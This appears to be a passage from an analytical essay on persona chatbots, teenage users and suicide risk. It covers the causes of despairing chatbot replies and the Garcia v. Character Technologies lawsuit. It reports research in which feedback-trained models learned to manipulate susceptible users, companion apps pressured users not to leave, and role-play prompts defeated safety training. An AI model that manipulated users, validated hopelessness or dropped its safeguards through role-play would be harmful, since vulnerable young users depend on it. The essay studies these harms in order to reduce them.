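Answering as the knight is appropriate when the question clearly belongs to the story, for example when the squire has just lost a battle, the user has been joking throughout, and nothing in her earlier chats suggests distress. Breaking character is appropriate when she says she means it, talks about wanting to die or mentions a plan. It is also appropriate if she said such things last week, since the app may have that history even if the current scene gives no sign of it.

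In many cases it will be unclear whether the girl is speaking for herself or as the squire. If the knight says "What made you ask?", she may answer as the squire. It would be clearer for the bot to step out of the story and ask, in one plain sentence, whether the question is hers or the squire's. That would interrupt the scene if she was only playing, but it would keep the bot from treating a crisis as fiction.

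Developers shouldn't make the bot wait to respond until it can predict what a teenager will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide-prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Specialists with a full medical history can't reliably identify those few, and a chatbot usually has only the chat. But it can respond to what the teenager has written, which an article's author, writing for thousands of strangers, cannot do.

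Too many interruptions would cause problems too. If the bot breaks character at every sad line, users may learn which words to avoid and hint instead, and the chatbots in the *SAFE-Teen* tests handled hints poorly. A teenager might also move to an app with fewer safeguards.

How the bot responds to the girl's answer matters as much. If she says the question was the squire's, the story can go on, preferably with less talk of death. If she says it was her own, the bot should keep talking to her after giving her a number. It can continue in plain language, help her decide whom to tell and ask again whether she is safe. The knight should not return in the next message as though nothing had happened, as a character did in one of the test chats after the app's filter intervened late.

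How much comfort the bot should offer is less certain. Only four of the six experts who reviewed Liao and colleagues' definitions agreed with the one for replacing professional care. If specialists disagree about where support turns into amateur therapy, developers would be wise to keep the bot's part short and practical.

The Jed Foundation says that no emotionally responsive chatbot should be offered to anyone under 18, arguing that such bots delay help-seeking, undermine real relationships and create false intimacy. Samaritans also says that minors should not have access to emotionally responsive companions. Their wording on this point is nearly identical, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be.

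Their objection applies whatever the character says. A knight who always answers perfectly could still become the only one a lonely teenager talks to, and safe-messaging rules don't address that. It is less clear whether the objection covers a bot that only narrates an adventure, since Jed's main concern is software that simulates friendship, romance or therapy.

### Do the rules silence honest talk about suffering?

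Some writers have had this worry about safe messaging from the start. The Society of Authors' *Safe and informed* says that the society, a British writers' organisation, was apprehensive when Samaritans asked it to help with a guide, because it never tells writers what to write. It did eventually help. Samaritans' *Guidance for depictions of suicide and self-harm in literature* states that the aim is not to deter authors from the subject.

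The guidelines allow characters to express plenty of grief. The National Action Alliance encourages scriptwriters to show how suicide affects the people left behind and how they recover. The knight may say that he has bad nights, and a widow may describe her loss.

But following the guidelines does limit fiction. A tragedy may try to make its hero's suicide understandable, which Samaritans advises journalists not to do. A novelist can weigh that advice against the needs of a finished book and reject it. A chatbot developer cannot read the scene before the reader does, may know that she is 14, and has software writing to her personally. In those circumstances, giving up some tragic endings seems reasonable.

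A stronger version of the objection is that an app may take away the one place where a teenager was willing to talk about suicide if it blocks her message for mentioning it. Some young people feel safer talking about suicide online because they feel more heard or accepted there, according to ReachOut's *How to talk safely about suicide online*. People with experience of suicidal thoughts told Samaritans that chatbots can feel less judgmental than people, and that some find chatbots' kind phrases calming.

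Safe-messaging rules limit what a journalist or screenwriter says to an audience. In a persona chat, the character is in the writer's position, so the restrictions should apply to its replies and not to the user's messages. #chatsafe does advise young people on their own posts, but mainly because other young people will read them. A private chat has no other reader to protect, so the user should be free to describe her despair as bluntly as she likes.

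## Do despairing outputs come from the training data or from the character's design?

Despairing outputs come from both the training data and the character's design, as well as from other choices the developer makes. General training teaches a language model to write despairing text. Fine-tuning, the character definition and the conversation then make a despairing reply more or less likely, and weak filters let it through. No published experiment seems to have varied these stages one at a time on a persona app and counted despairing outputs, so most of the evidence comes from tests of general assistants or of other kinds of harmful answer.

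Before the disgraced knight's line "I stopped expecting anything from life long ago" appears on a teenager's phone, a company has picked a model, trained it further and decided how to select and check its replies, and a user has written the character. Chai Research has described much of this process for its persona app, Chai. Outsiders can't inspect Character.AI's training data, training goals or filters, so conclusions about that app are less certain.

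### General training on human writing

A language model's general training data includes novels, news and forum posts, and many of the people in them are unhappy. To predict what a grieving character will say next, the model has to learn how grieving people talk. By the end of this stage, it can write lines for a despairing knight or a cheerful innkeeper.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this learning inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern typical of that emotion, such as sadness. When they added a pattern to the model's activity while it was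 writing, the text expressed that emotion.

Claude used much the same internal patterns to represent an emotion, such as sadness, in the user, a fictional character or the assistant it normally plays. The patterns also behaved similarly in an earlier version of the model, before Anthropic had trained it as an assistant, so Sofroniew and colleagues think the model acquired them largely from general training. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

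This partly supports the "training data" explanation. A model could hardly express despair convincingly if it had been trained on no writing about it. But nearly all large models are trained on a great deal of sad writing, so that alone doesn't explain why they differ widely in how often they sound hopeless.

### Fine-tuning can add distress or remove it

The clearest evidence that later training matters comes from Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models questions and puzzles, some impossible, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the larger Gemma model reached a high score, compared with below 1% for models other than Gemma and Google's related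 Gemini models.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers compared three model families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, before and after fine-tuning. They took 20 of Gemma's most frustrated replies, cut them off partway, reworded them and had each model write the rest 50 times. The three families were broadly alike before fine-tuning. Afterwards, Gemma expressed more distress, while Qwen and OLMo expressed less. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma wrote highly frustrated continuations 6% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 2% before. The fine-tuned Qwen and OLMo wrote none.

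Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to favour calm replies over frustrated ones, using only 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to questions that weren't puzzles. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

Showing Gemma 650 calm replies, without frustrated ones for contrast, did not work. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) had more success training a model on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a mistake. This reduced the rise in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points. The improvement may have come from the examples of fixing mistakes, or just from having more data.

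Expressing frustration over a puzzle is very different from telling a teenager that life is hopeless, and none of these models was playing a character. A persona app also can't train out every gloomy reply, because users want some characters to be gloomy. But a small amount of further training changed the models' tone almost completely, with no change to their general training. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that the general training data makes despairing outputs unavoidable.

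Persona apps often fine-tune for the opposite effect. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's chatbot came to use a model trained further on novels and other literature. The researchers found that ordinary dialogue made its replies bland and fiction made them more captivating. Fiction presumably also made lines like the knight's more likely, though they did not measure that.

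Training a model to stay in role can also make it less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports tests of a small Meta Llama model before and after fine-tuning to play ten characters. Its average role-play score rose from 21.5 to 27.6, while its average safety score fell from 95.1 to 83.3. The characters included Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, but playing the physicist Stephen Hawking also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests. Part of the decline therefore seems to come from role-play training itself.

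A model can become gloomier internally without giving more hopeless replies. Anthropic's training of Claude strengthened the internal patterns for "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". In one test, a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people and relied on the chatbot instead. Before that training, the model replied that it was honoured by the user's trust and expressed some concern. Afterwards, its reply was more sombre but better for an isolated teenager, since it told the user directly that cutting off family was a warning sign.

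### Training on what keeps users talking

Developers can also train a model on users' reactions, such as their ratings or whether they write back. Chai, which runs a persona chatbot app, has published experiments with this method. Its researchers automatically labelled the chatbot's messages in 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to predict that label.

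Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one that the second model scored highest, unchanged. Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to this system or to the same chatbot without the scoring. When the second model was trained on 12 million examples, scoring lengthened the average conversation by about 51%.

A 30-day trial compared different goals for scoring replies. Choosing replies likely to continue the conversation lengthened chats by 24% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12%. When the scoring also avoided replies that users were likely to ask the chatbot to redo, chats lengthened by only 17%, but the share still active rose by 30%. A developer can therefore get more people to come back without choosing whatever makes each chat longest.

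None of these experiments checked whether users felt better or worse, or whether the replies became gloomier. The label couldn't have shown either, because someone who writes back out of worry counts the same as someone who is enjoying the story. For example, if the knight says he may hurt himself should his squire leave, and the girl playing the squire stays to calm him down, his threat would be labeled engaging.

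Choosing among drafts can change the rate of despair substantially without any change to the underlying model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each draft has a 5% chance of being despairing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of four is despairing is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A scoring model that always picked a despairing draft when there was one would raise the rate from 5% to 19%, and one that picked a despairing draft only when all four were despairing would cut the rate almost to zero. With 16 drafts, the upper limit would be 56%. Real scoring models don't follow either rule strictly, so the rate would fall between these limits.

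Companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o pose as a human user, chat with several apps and then say goodbye. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, it chatted with popular characters. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Training for engagement could produce such replies, but so could general training on romances in which lovers beg each other to stay. The test can't separate these causes because it recorded only what the apps said.

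A laboratory experiment comes closer to showing cause. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Llama model that its maker had already trained to be safe. In one setting, simulated users told the model about harmful things they wanted to do, such as using drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported their plans. The researchers trained the model on that feedback, then repeated the process with new conversations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the behaviour.

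They then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged harm only in them. This is worrying for teenagers who feel hopeless, because they may well prefer a character that agrees with them. If they rate agreement highly, a model could learn to agree with them while giving everyone else ordinary replies, and an average across all users would barely change.

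The usual remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples throughout training did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in one it led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. It shows that feedback training can create harmful behavior in a safe model, not that any company has done so. The public does not know whether Character.AI trains its models on ratings or time spent in ways that could have this effect.

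### What the character definition adds

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes how users could create a character by choosing keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", which the app then used to shape the character's replies. Someone could presumably ask for a bitter character just as easily. Other apps take much longer definitions, and an author can write hopelessness into the knight's sample dialogue. If the knight then repeats it, the definition is plainly part of the cause.

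Definitions also have less obvious effects. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three freely available models to play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity in each. The roles differed most in how far they were from the helpful assistant that the models play by default. In the Llama model, tutors and consultants were close to the assistant, while ghosts, hermits and bards were far from it.

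The researchers next tested whether that distance made harmful answers more likely. They gave a Qwen model a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request, using all 275 roles and 440 requests. The further a role had moved the model from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. Taking on a distant role seems to weaken the model's assistant habits, and the character's traits then affect what replaces them.

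Character instructions can have a very large effect. The three models in Lu and colleagues' tests gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions when they had no role to play, and to between 65% and 89% when they were told to play characters who would want to answer. The models were the same in both conditions, so the instructions caused the difference. However, other researchers had written those instructions specifically to defeat safety training, which most people who write a sad knight character are not trying to do.

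Characters on real apps vary less. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested characters on 16 platforms with 5,000 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers. On each platform, they chose 100 of the most popular characters and 100 at random, and asked each character 50 questions. The characters on every platform differed more than chance would explain.

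A character's personality was one of the features most closely associated with safety. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones did so about 10 points less often. Characters who disliked the user were less safe than those who liked the user. But characters with a history of suffering were slightly safer than others, so a tragic past doesn't seem to be a problem in itself, at least for the harms this test covered.

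Differences between platforms were larger, with rates of unsafe answers ranging from 39% to about 80%. That suggests the company's choices matter more than the character's personality, but the platforms also host different characters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those choices. Wei and colleagues asked single questions in fresh chats, and none of their 16 categories was specifically about self-harm or hopelessness.

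The three Character.AI characters in Liao and colleagues' tests had similar scores, which also suggests that the model matters more than the character's design, though with so few characters the similarity could be coincidence. In the other large companion-app test, Juneja and Lomidze used one boyfriend character and one girlfriend character. They avoided some of Character.AI's more extreme options, such as "Toxic Girlfriend", because these could have inflated the rate of harm. They found a higher rate on Character.AI than on Replika, but both the model and the character differed between the apps, so the result can't show which was responsible.

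Defining a character as kind may also carry a risk. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude with a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested, politely, that coincidence was more likely. When the researchers strengthened its internal pattern for "loving", it told the user they had a gift. Defining a character as a devoted partner might likewise make a model more likely to agree with a user who says nothing will improve, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

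### What the conversation and memory add

A model can also encourage suicidal thoughts without any character definition. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a simulated user in distress grew attached to a Llama model that had not been told to play a character. The model's replies were cautious at first, but later claimed a special bond with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, its reply was approving. The model's internal activity had moved steadily away from its assistant persona during the conversation.

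The researchers chose that example because it went wrong, but they found the same drift across hundreds of simulated conversations. Models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or editing, and moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether AI is conscious. Personal disclosures by a vulnerable user were among the messages most likely to cause this drift.

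The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. So a single bleak message can have a strong effect, and a practical question can reverse it. In a different case study, a Qwen model playing a criminal began to refuse some harmful requests after the user asked for several ordinary explanations.

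Frustration also builds under repeated pressure. In the Gemma tests, average frustration rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, four rejections raised frustration by 4.25 points on ordinary requests. A test that stops after one question would miss most of this increase.

Training a model to stay calm may not be enough once a chat has gone badly wrong. When Soligo and colleagues gave their calmer version of Gemma the beginning of an extremely distressed reply to finish, its continuations were still highly frustrated 38% of the time. Continuing a distressed reply is a harsher test than answering a new message, which may be why this result looks worse than the Qwen example. It still gives persona app developers a reason to intervene before the character and the user have spent an hour agreeing that life is pointless.

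How long such an exchange can affect later replies depends on what the app stores. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotional patterns in Claude followed the passage it was processing and did not persist like a person's mood. A model can still return to an earlier emotion by referring back to the text. So if the knight is still bleak on Tuesday after a bleak chat on Monday, it is probably because the app has given the model Monday's messages again or because his character definition makes him bleak every day.

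Apps differ in how much of a long conversation the model can see. Wei and colleagues report that most platforms let it see a fairly large amount, and that many sell subscriptions that let it see more. Longer memory might help a character recall that a user was suicidal last week, but it might also keep feeding the model the hopeless things that it and the user said. No study seems to have changed only the memory and measured the effect on despairing outputs, although a developer could easily do this.

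### What filters let through

The last stage is the filter, which checks messages before or after they appear. It can reduce harm from all the earlier stages. If 10 in every 1,000 replies are despairing and the filter stops 80% of them, 2 get through. If changes to the model or the character's definition raise the number to 50, the same filter lets 10 through.

That arithmetic assumes the filter catches every kind of despairing output equally well, which is unlikely. Software can look for the words in an explicit invitation to die, but a reply that simply agrees with a hopeless user may contain no such words. Training can even teach a model to produce what the filter misses. Williams and colleagues screened their training data, but in some settings the model still learned harmful replies from borderline conversations that had passed the screening.

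Filters on persona apps also let through sexual content, which is probably easier to recognise than a character's quiet agreement that life is hopeless. Wei and colleagues tested characters that were not supposed to produce adult content, and the characters gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about it.

A developer can also adjust a model's internal activity as it writes. Lu and colleagues measured how closely this activity matched the assistant character and, whenever the match fell below a set level, changed the activity just enough to restore that level. This cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on general tests. When they replayed the distressed user's messages to Llama, the adjusted model identified the danger and suggested contact with other people.

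The method could suit persona apps, since the adjusted Qwen model would still take on a role while redirecting harmful requests. But the researchers did not examine whether the characters were still fun to talk to. Most users would be disappointed if a ghost character sounded like a consultant, so a developer might apply the adjustment only when a chat turns to real distress.

### Training data or character design?

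Neither training data nor character design fully explains despairing outputs. Similar models produce them at different rates, and 280 pairs of puzzle answers were enough to reduce them in Gemma, so training data can't be the whole cause. Character design can't be either, because a Llama model with no assigned character responded approvingly to a distressed user's wish to leave the world.

"Training data" and "character design" are too broad to be much use as explanations. Training data includes both the novels that nearly every model is trained on and the examples a particular company picked to make its characters more captivating. Character design includes both a paragraph written by a 16-year-old and the company's decisions to host the character, recommend it and run it on a model that rarely leaves its role. When a developer blames the training data for despairing outputs, the cause may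 still be the developer's own choices.

The most defensible account is that general training makes despair possible, while the character's definition, the conversation and the training goals make it more or less likely. A missing or weak filter then lets it reach the user. Each factor's contribution probably varies with the type of output. The knight's definition may explain most of his gloom about his own life. Agreement with a user's hopelessness seems more likely to come from fine-tuning and the user's own messages. It occurs with kind characters as well as bleak ones.

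### A swap test

A developer could measure these contributions by keeping the model the same and changing the character, then keeping the character and changing the model. The table shows invented results for two characters and two models. Each figure is the share of chats with at least one despairing output.

| Invented example | Cheerful innkeeper | Disgraced knight |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 6% |
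| Model B | 4% | 24% |

Both the character and the model affect the rate of despairing outputs. Replacing the innkeeper with the knight multiplies the rate by six on either model, and replacing model A with model B multiplies it by four for either character. A developer that looked only at the characters would miss that switching from model B to model A cuts the knight's rate by three-quarters, with no change to his definition.

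There is no single way to divide the knight's 24% between his definition and the model, because each multiplies the other's effect. The most dangerous combination is 23 percentage points above the safest, and that difference can be correctly divided in two ways. If the developer starts from the safest combination and changes the character first, the character adds 5 points and the model adds 18. If the developer changes the model first, the model adds 3 and the character adds 20.

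A useful test would need more than two characters, because a single character might have some quirk. It could use 50 gloomy and 50 cheerful character definitions that teenagers actually use. It should include thousands of chats, since despairing outputs may be rare. With 1,000 chats in each condition, a measured rate of 6% would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, and a rate of 1% to within about 0.6.

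The test should also separate the character's direct effect on its replies from its indirect effect through the user. If the knight is gloomy, a simulated teenager may become gloomy too, and her messages will then make his replies more despairing. Researchers can send every character the same messages to measure the direct effect, then let the simulated user respond freely to measure both effects together.

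Running every combination with the app's filter on and off would show how much the filter contributes. To separate the effects of general training from those of fine-tuning, the developer would also need to test the model from before fine-tuning, as Soligo and colleagues did. People should check a sample of the ratings, including how each despairing output was classified.

Outsiders could run part of this test now. Some platforms let users choose which model plays a character, according to Wei and colleagues, so researchers could keep the knight and change the model. They could also copy public definitions into models that anyone can download. But on most platforms, the full definition is hidden and only the company can change a character's model or switch off its filter. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which relied on public information,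 collected a large number of character pages but could study only how people create characters, not how others use them.

### What a swap test would say about responsibility

A swap test would show which changes reduce despairing outputs, but it would not by itself show who is to blame for them. If the rate of these outputs were high with every character, the people who wrote the characters could reasonably say the fault lay elsewhere. If it were high only with gloomy characters, the developer still could not simply blame the writers, because it supplied the model that turned a sad backstory into despairing messages and could have tested popular characters before recommending them to teenagers.

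Developers have a fair point that users influence what a chatbot says. An author may write a character to encourage suicide, and a user may reject replies until the bot says something bleak. In those cases the author or user has helped cause the result. An adult who published such a character for teenagers would deserve serious moral blame, whereas a distressed 14-year-old who wrote one for herself would need help.

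Even then, the developer usually controls more of the process than anyone else. It chooses the model, the fine-tuning, the training goals, the form that authors fill in, the memory, how the app picks a reply, and the filter. Only the developer can compare results across millions of chats. An author typically sees a text box and a few test conversations, and may not know that a line meant as atmosphere will make the character agree with a suicidal user.

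Some of the responsibility may lie with another company. Chai built its chatbot on GPT-J, which others had trained, and many persona apps also start from existing models. An app's developer may not know everything in such a model's training data, but can still test how the model behaves when playing a despairing knight and choose another model if the results are bad. Wei and colleagues found that popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, with a clear difference on eight. If despairing outputs follow the same pattern, a developer could start by testing the characters most popular with teenagers.

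## Does a developer owe a young user a legal duty of care?

Control over how a chatbot behaves can create legal as well as moral obligations. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the company behind Character.AI could owe a young user a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to expose others to foreseeable harm. But she was ruling on a mother's untested allegations, and the parties settled before trial. No appeals court seems to have decided the question. American courts have rejected most lawsuits that blamed a song, game or film for a death, so a family will probably do better challenging how a company built its chatbot than what a character said. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

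### Negligence and strict product liability

A family suing for negligence has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the law required the developer to take care towards people like the user.
2. Breach: the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link is close enough to make the developer answerable.
4. Damage: the user suffered a harm that the law compensates, such as injury or death.

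Suppose a 15-year-old girl stops role-playing and tells a chatbot playing a disgraced knight that she wants to die, and it agrees that nothing will improve. If she then hurts herself, her family would argue that the company should have planned for distressed teenagers, that a reasonable company would have made the bot break character, and that she would have been safe if it had.

To decide whether a company breached its duty, some judges use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Breaking character for one message is a small burden and a child's death is an enormous loss, so even a small probability of death could make it careless to stay in character. But the burden also includes some spoiled stories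 and some users who learn to hide their distress.

Under strict product liability, a family can win without proving that the company was careless, but it must first persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. It must then show that the company supplied the product with a defect and that the defect caused the harm. The defect may be in the design, or it may be a missing warning. One common test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, argue that ChatGPT failed that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

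### Why lawsuits over suicide are hard to win

American law traditionally imposes no general duty to prevent another person's suicide, except where there is custody or some other special relationship. Florida courts, for example, have based a hospital's duty to a confined patient on its power to supervise and restrain that patient. An app developer has no such power over a teenage user.

Causation is the other traditional obstacle. Courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, particularly where the defendant had a duty to guard against suicide. For example, a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient can't escape liability by arguing that the suicide broke the chain. If a court decided that developers must protect users from suicide, causation would also be easier to prove.

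The family would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to their own child's death. In its defence to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently, but they do not by themselves defeat the claim, because the law does not require the defendant's conduct to be the only cause of death.

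Research on suicide contagion would give a family limited help in a civil case, where it must show that its account is more likely true than not. Suppose despairing characters raised users' suicide risk by 13%, the figure for news of celebrity suicides. Of every 113 deaths among users, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the characters caused any particular death would be about 12%. For that chance to pass 50%, the risk would have to more than double, a benchmark that some courts have used in cases about drugs and chemicals. The odds of suicidal behaviour are 2.64 times as high after a friend's attempt, but that figure would pass the benchmark only if contagion explained the whole difference and a character affected a teenager as a friend does. The family would have to rely mainly on the chat logs, their timing and the accounts of people who knew the child.

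### What the Florida court decided

The order came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, against the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants had asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. On such a motion, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, support a plausible legal claim, so Judge Anne Conway did not find that Character.AI was defective, that anyone had been careless or that the app had caused the boy's death.

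Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. She argued that a duty arose instead from the company's control over its app, which she alleged it had aimed at minors. The judge said she had cited no authority for a duty on that basis.

But Florida law offers another basis for a duty of care. In a 1992 case about a man injured by an underground power cable, the state's supreme court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that the defendant is in a position to control. Garcia's complaint alleged repeatedly that the defendants knew the dangers of the technology. The judge concluded that by releasing Character.AI to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and so had a duty to reduce it or see that others took enough precautions.

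The judge treated the developer's control over the risk as enough to create a duty of care, even though the developer did not control the boy. That makes good sense for a company that can change its model overnight, but the judge explained it in only a few sentences. The same reasoning would cover almost any widely used product with known dangers, and it leaves open which precautions would have been enough.

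The defendants also argued that product liability does not apply to Character.AI because it is a service. Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, although they may treat the thing that delivers them as one. The judge drew on a 2022 Florida ruling about a man hit by a Lyft driver. The man blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because his claim concerned the app itself, not any ideas in it.

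Garcia objected to sexual conversations and to characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected that the company did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed characters with human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

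The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including damages awards by courts. The company relied on its users' right to receive the characters' words. The judge agreed that it could raise its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company also had to show that the characters' words were speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that they were.

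Her reasoning depended on whether a chatbot's output expresses something. The defendants compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she said they had not explained how the two were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed software that removes social media posts. When people program the software to remove a particular view, it carries out their choice, but Barrett wondered whether any person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove.

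The judge's rulings on the other claims against the company were mostly in Garcia's favour:

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | May continue | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
| Negligence through breaking a child-protection law | May continue | Neither side had properly argued whether the sexual chats fell under the law |
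| Deceptive trade practices | May continue | Characters allegedly insisted they were real, and the boy allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | May continue | The company allegedly received subscription fees and the boy's personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and was aimed at the son, not the mother |

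The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component and for aiding the app's developer. She alleged that Google built the underlying model, supplied computing services the app could not run without, and knew of the dangers from its own employees' research. The ruling matters because many persona apps run on another company's model. But the judge said Garcia would not have shown that Google supplied a component if she had alleged only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public.

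### Songs, games and films blamed for deaths

In earlier cases, families who blamed entertainment for a death usually lost before trial. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, considered Character Technologies' request for dismissal and found extensive precedent for the company's free-speech argument. Calvert writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

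Two of the best-known cases concerned the same song by the singer Ozzy Osbourne. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that the song had led to a 19-year-old's suicide. It held that the First Amendment protected the song, which did not direct any listener to act at once, and that Osbourne and his record company could not have foreseen the death. In *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), a federal court in Georgia rejected another family's claim that the song carried a hidden message.

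In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide. The trial judge held in 1989 that the First Amendment protects such a game even if its only purpose is entertainment, and the appeals court refused to extend strict liability "to words or pictures". In *James v. Meow Media*, parents of pupils killed in a school shooting sued companies behind video games, a film and websites. The same appeals court held in 2002 that the ideas in them were not products and that the companies owed no duty, because they could not reasonably have foreseen what the boy who shot the pupils would do.

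The lawsuit over *13 Reasons Why* came closest to a modern design claim. A girl's family alleged that Netflix's recommendation system had steered the series to vulnerable children without warning them. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in 2022 because she saw it as a challenge to the series' content. A year later, she allowed product claims against social media companies over some features of their platforms. She compared those features to physical goods and distinguished them from "ideas, content, and free expression".

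A persona chatbot differs from these works in ways that help a family suing its developer. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and could not hear a listener answer, whereas a chatbot writes to one child, who may have mentioned her age and her suicidal thoughts. Garcia also alleged that the developers had specific warnings about how people respond to such software. These differences make harm easier to foresee. They help less against the First Amendment argument, because the Supreme Court gave interactivity as one of its reasons for protecting video games.

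### Critics and defenders of the order

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman objects most strongly to the judge's doubts about speech. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who the speaker is. He partly blames the defendants, who relied on users' right to listen and so avoided saying whether they were the publishers themselves. This kept other defences open but confused the issue. He adds that Barrett's remarks are not law and that the judge ignored *Angelilli v. Activision*, a recent Illinois ruling. In that case, the court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because the First Amendment still protects expression that holds people's attention.

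The free-speech group FIRE makes a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It calls the judge's analysis cursory and compares AI output to expression that people create with any other tool. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (23 June 2025), FIRE also asked her to allow an immediate appeal.

Garcia's lawyers praised the order but exaggerated it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) said the characters' words are not protected speech, a question the judge had left open. It also called the model a product without mentioning her exception for ideas and expressions. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, is more accurate and includes that exception.

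A better defence accepts that the output may be speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that speech is not automatically protected by the Constitution, and noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to die by suicide. In the same article, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a critic of the lawsuits argued that people should be free to create works without fearing a jury's reaction to what a tiny fraction of the audience does. This argument suits a tragic novel but is much weaker for a message urging a particular 14-year-old to die.

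AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* explains that if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, most claims would probably fail unless a family could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. The test requires speech that is intended and likely to produce immediate lawless action. It is hard to apply to suicide, which is generally not a crime in the United States, and even harder to apply to software, because a model has no intention in the ordinary sense.

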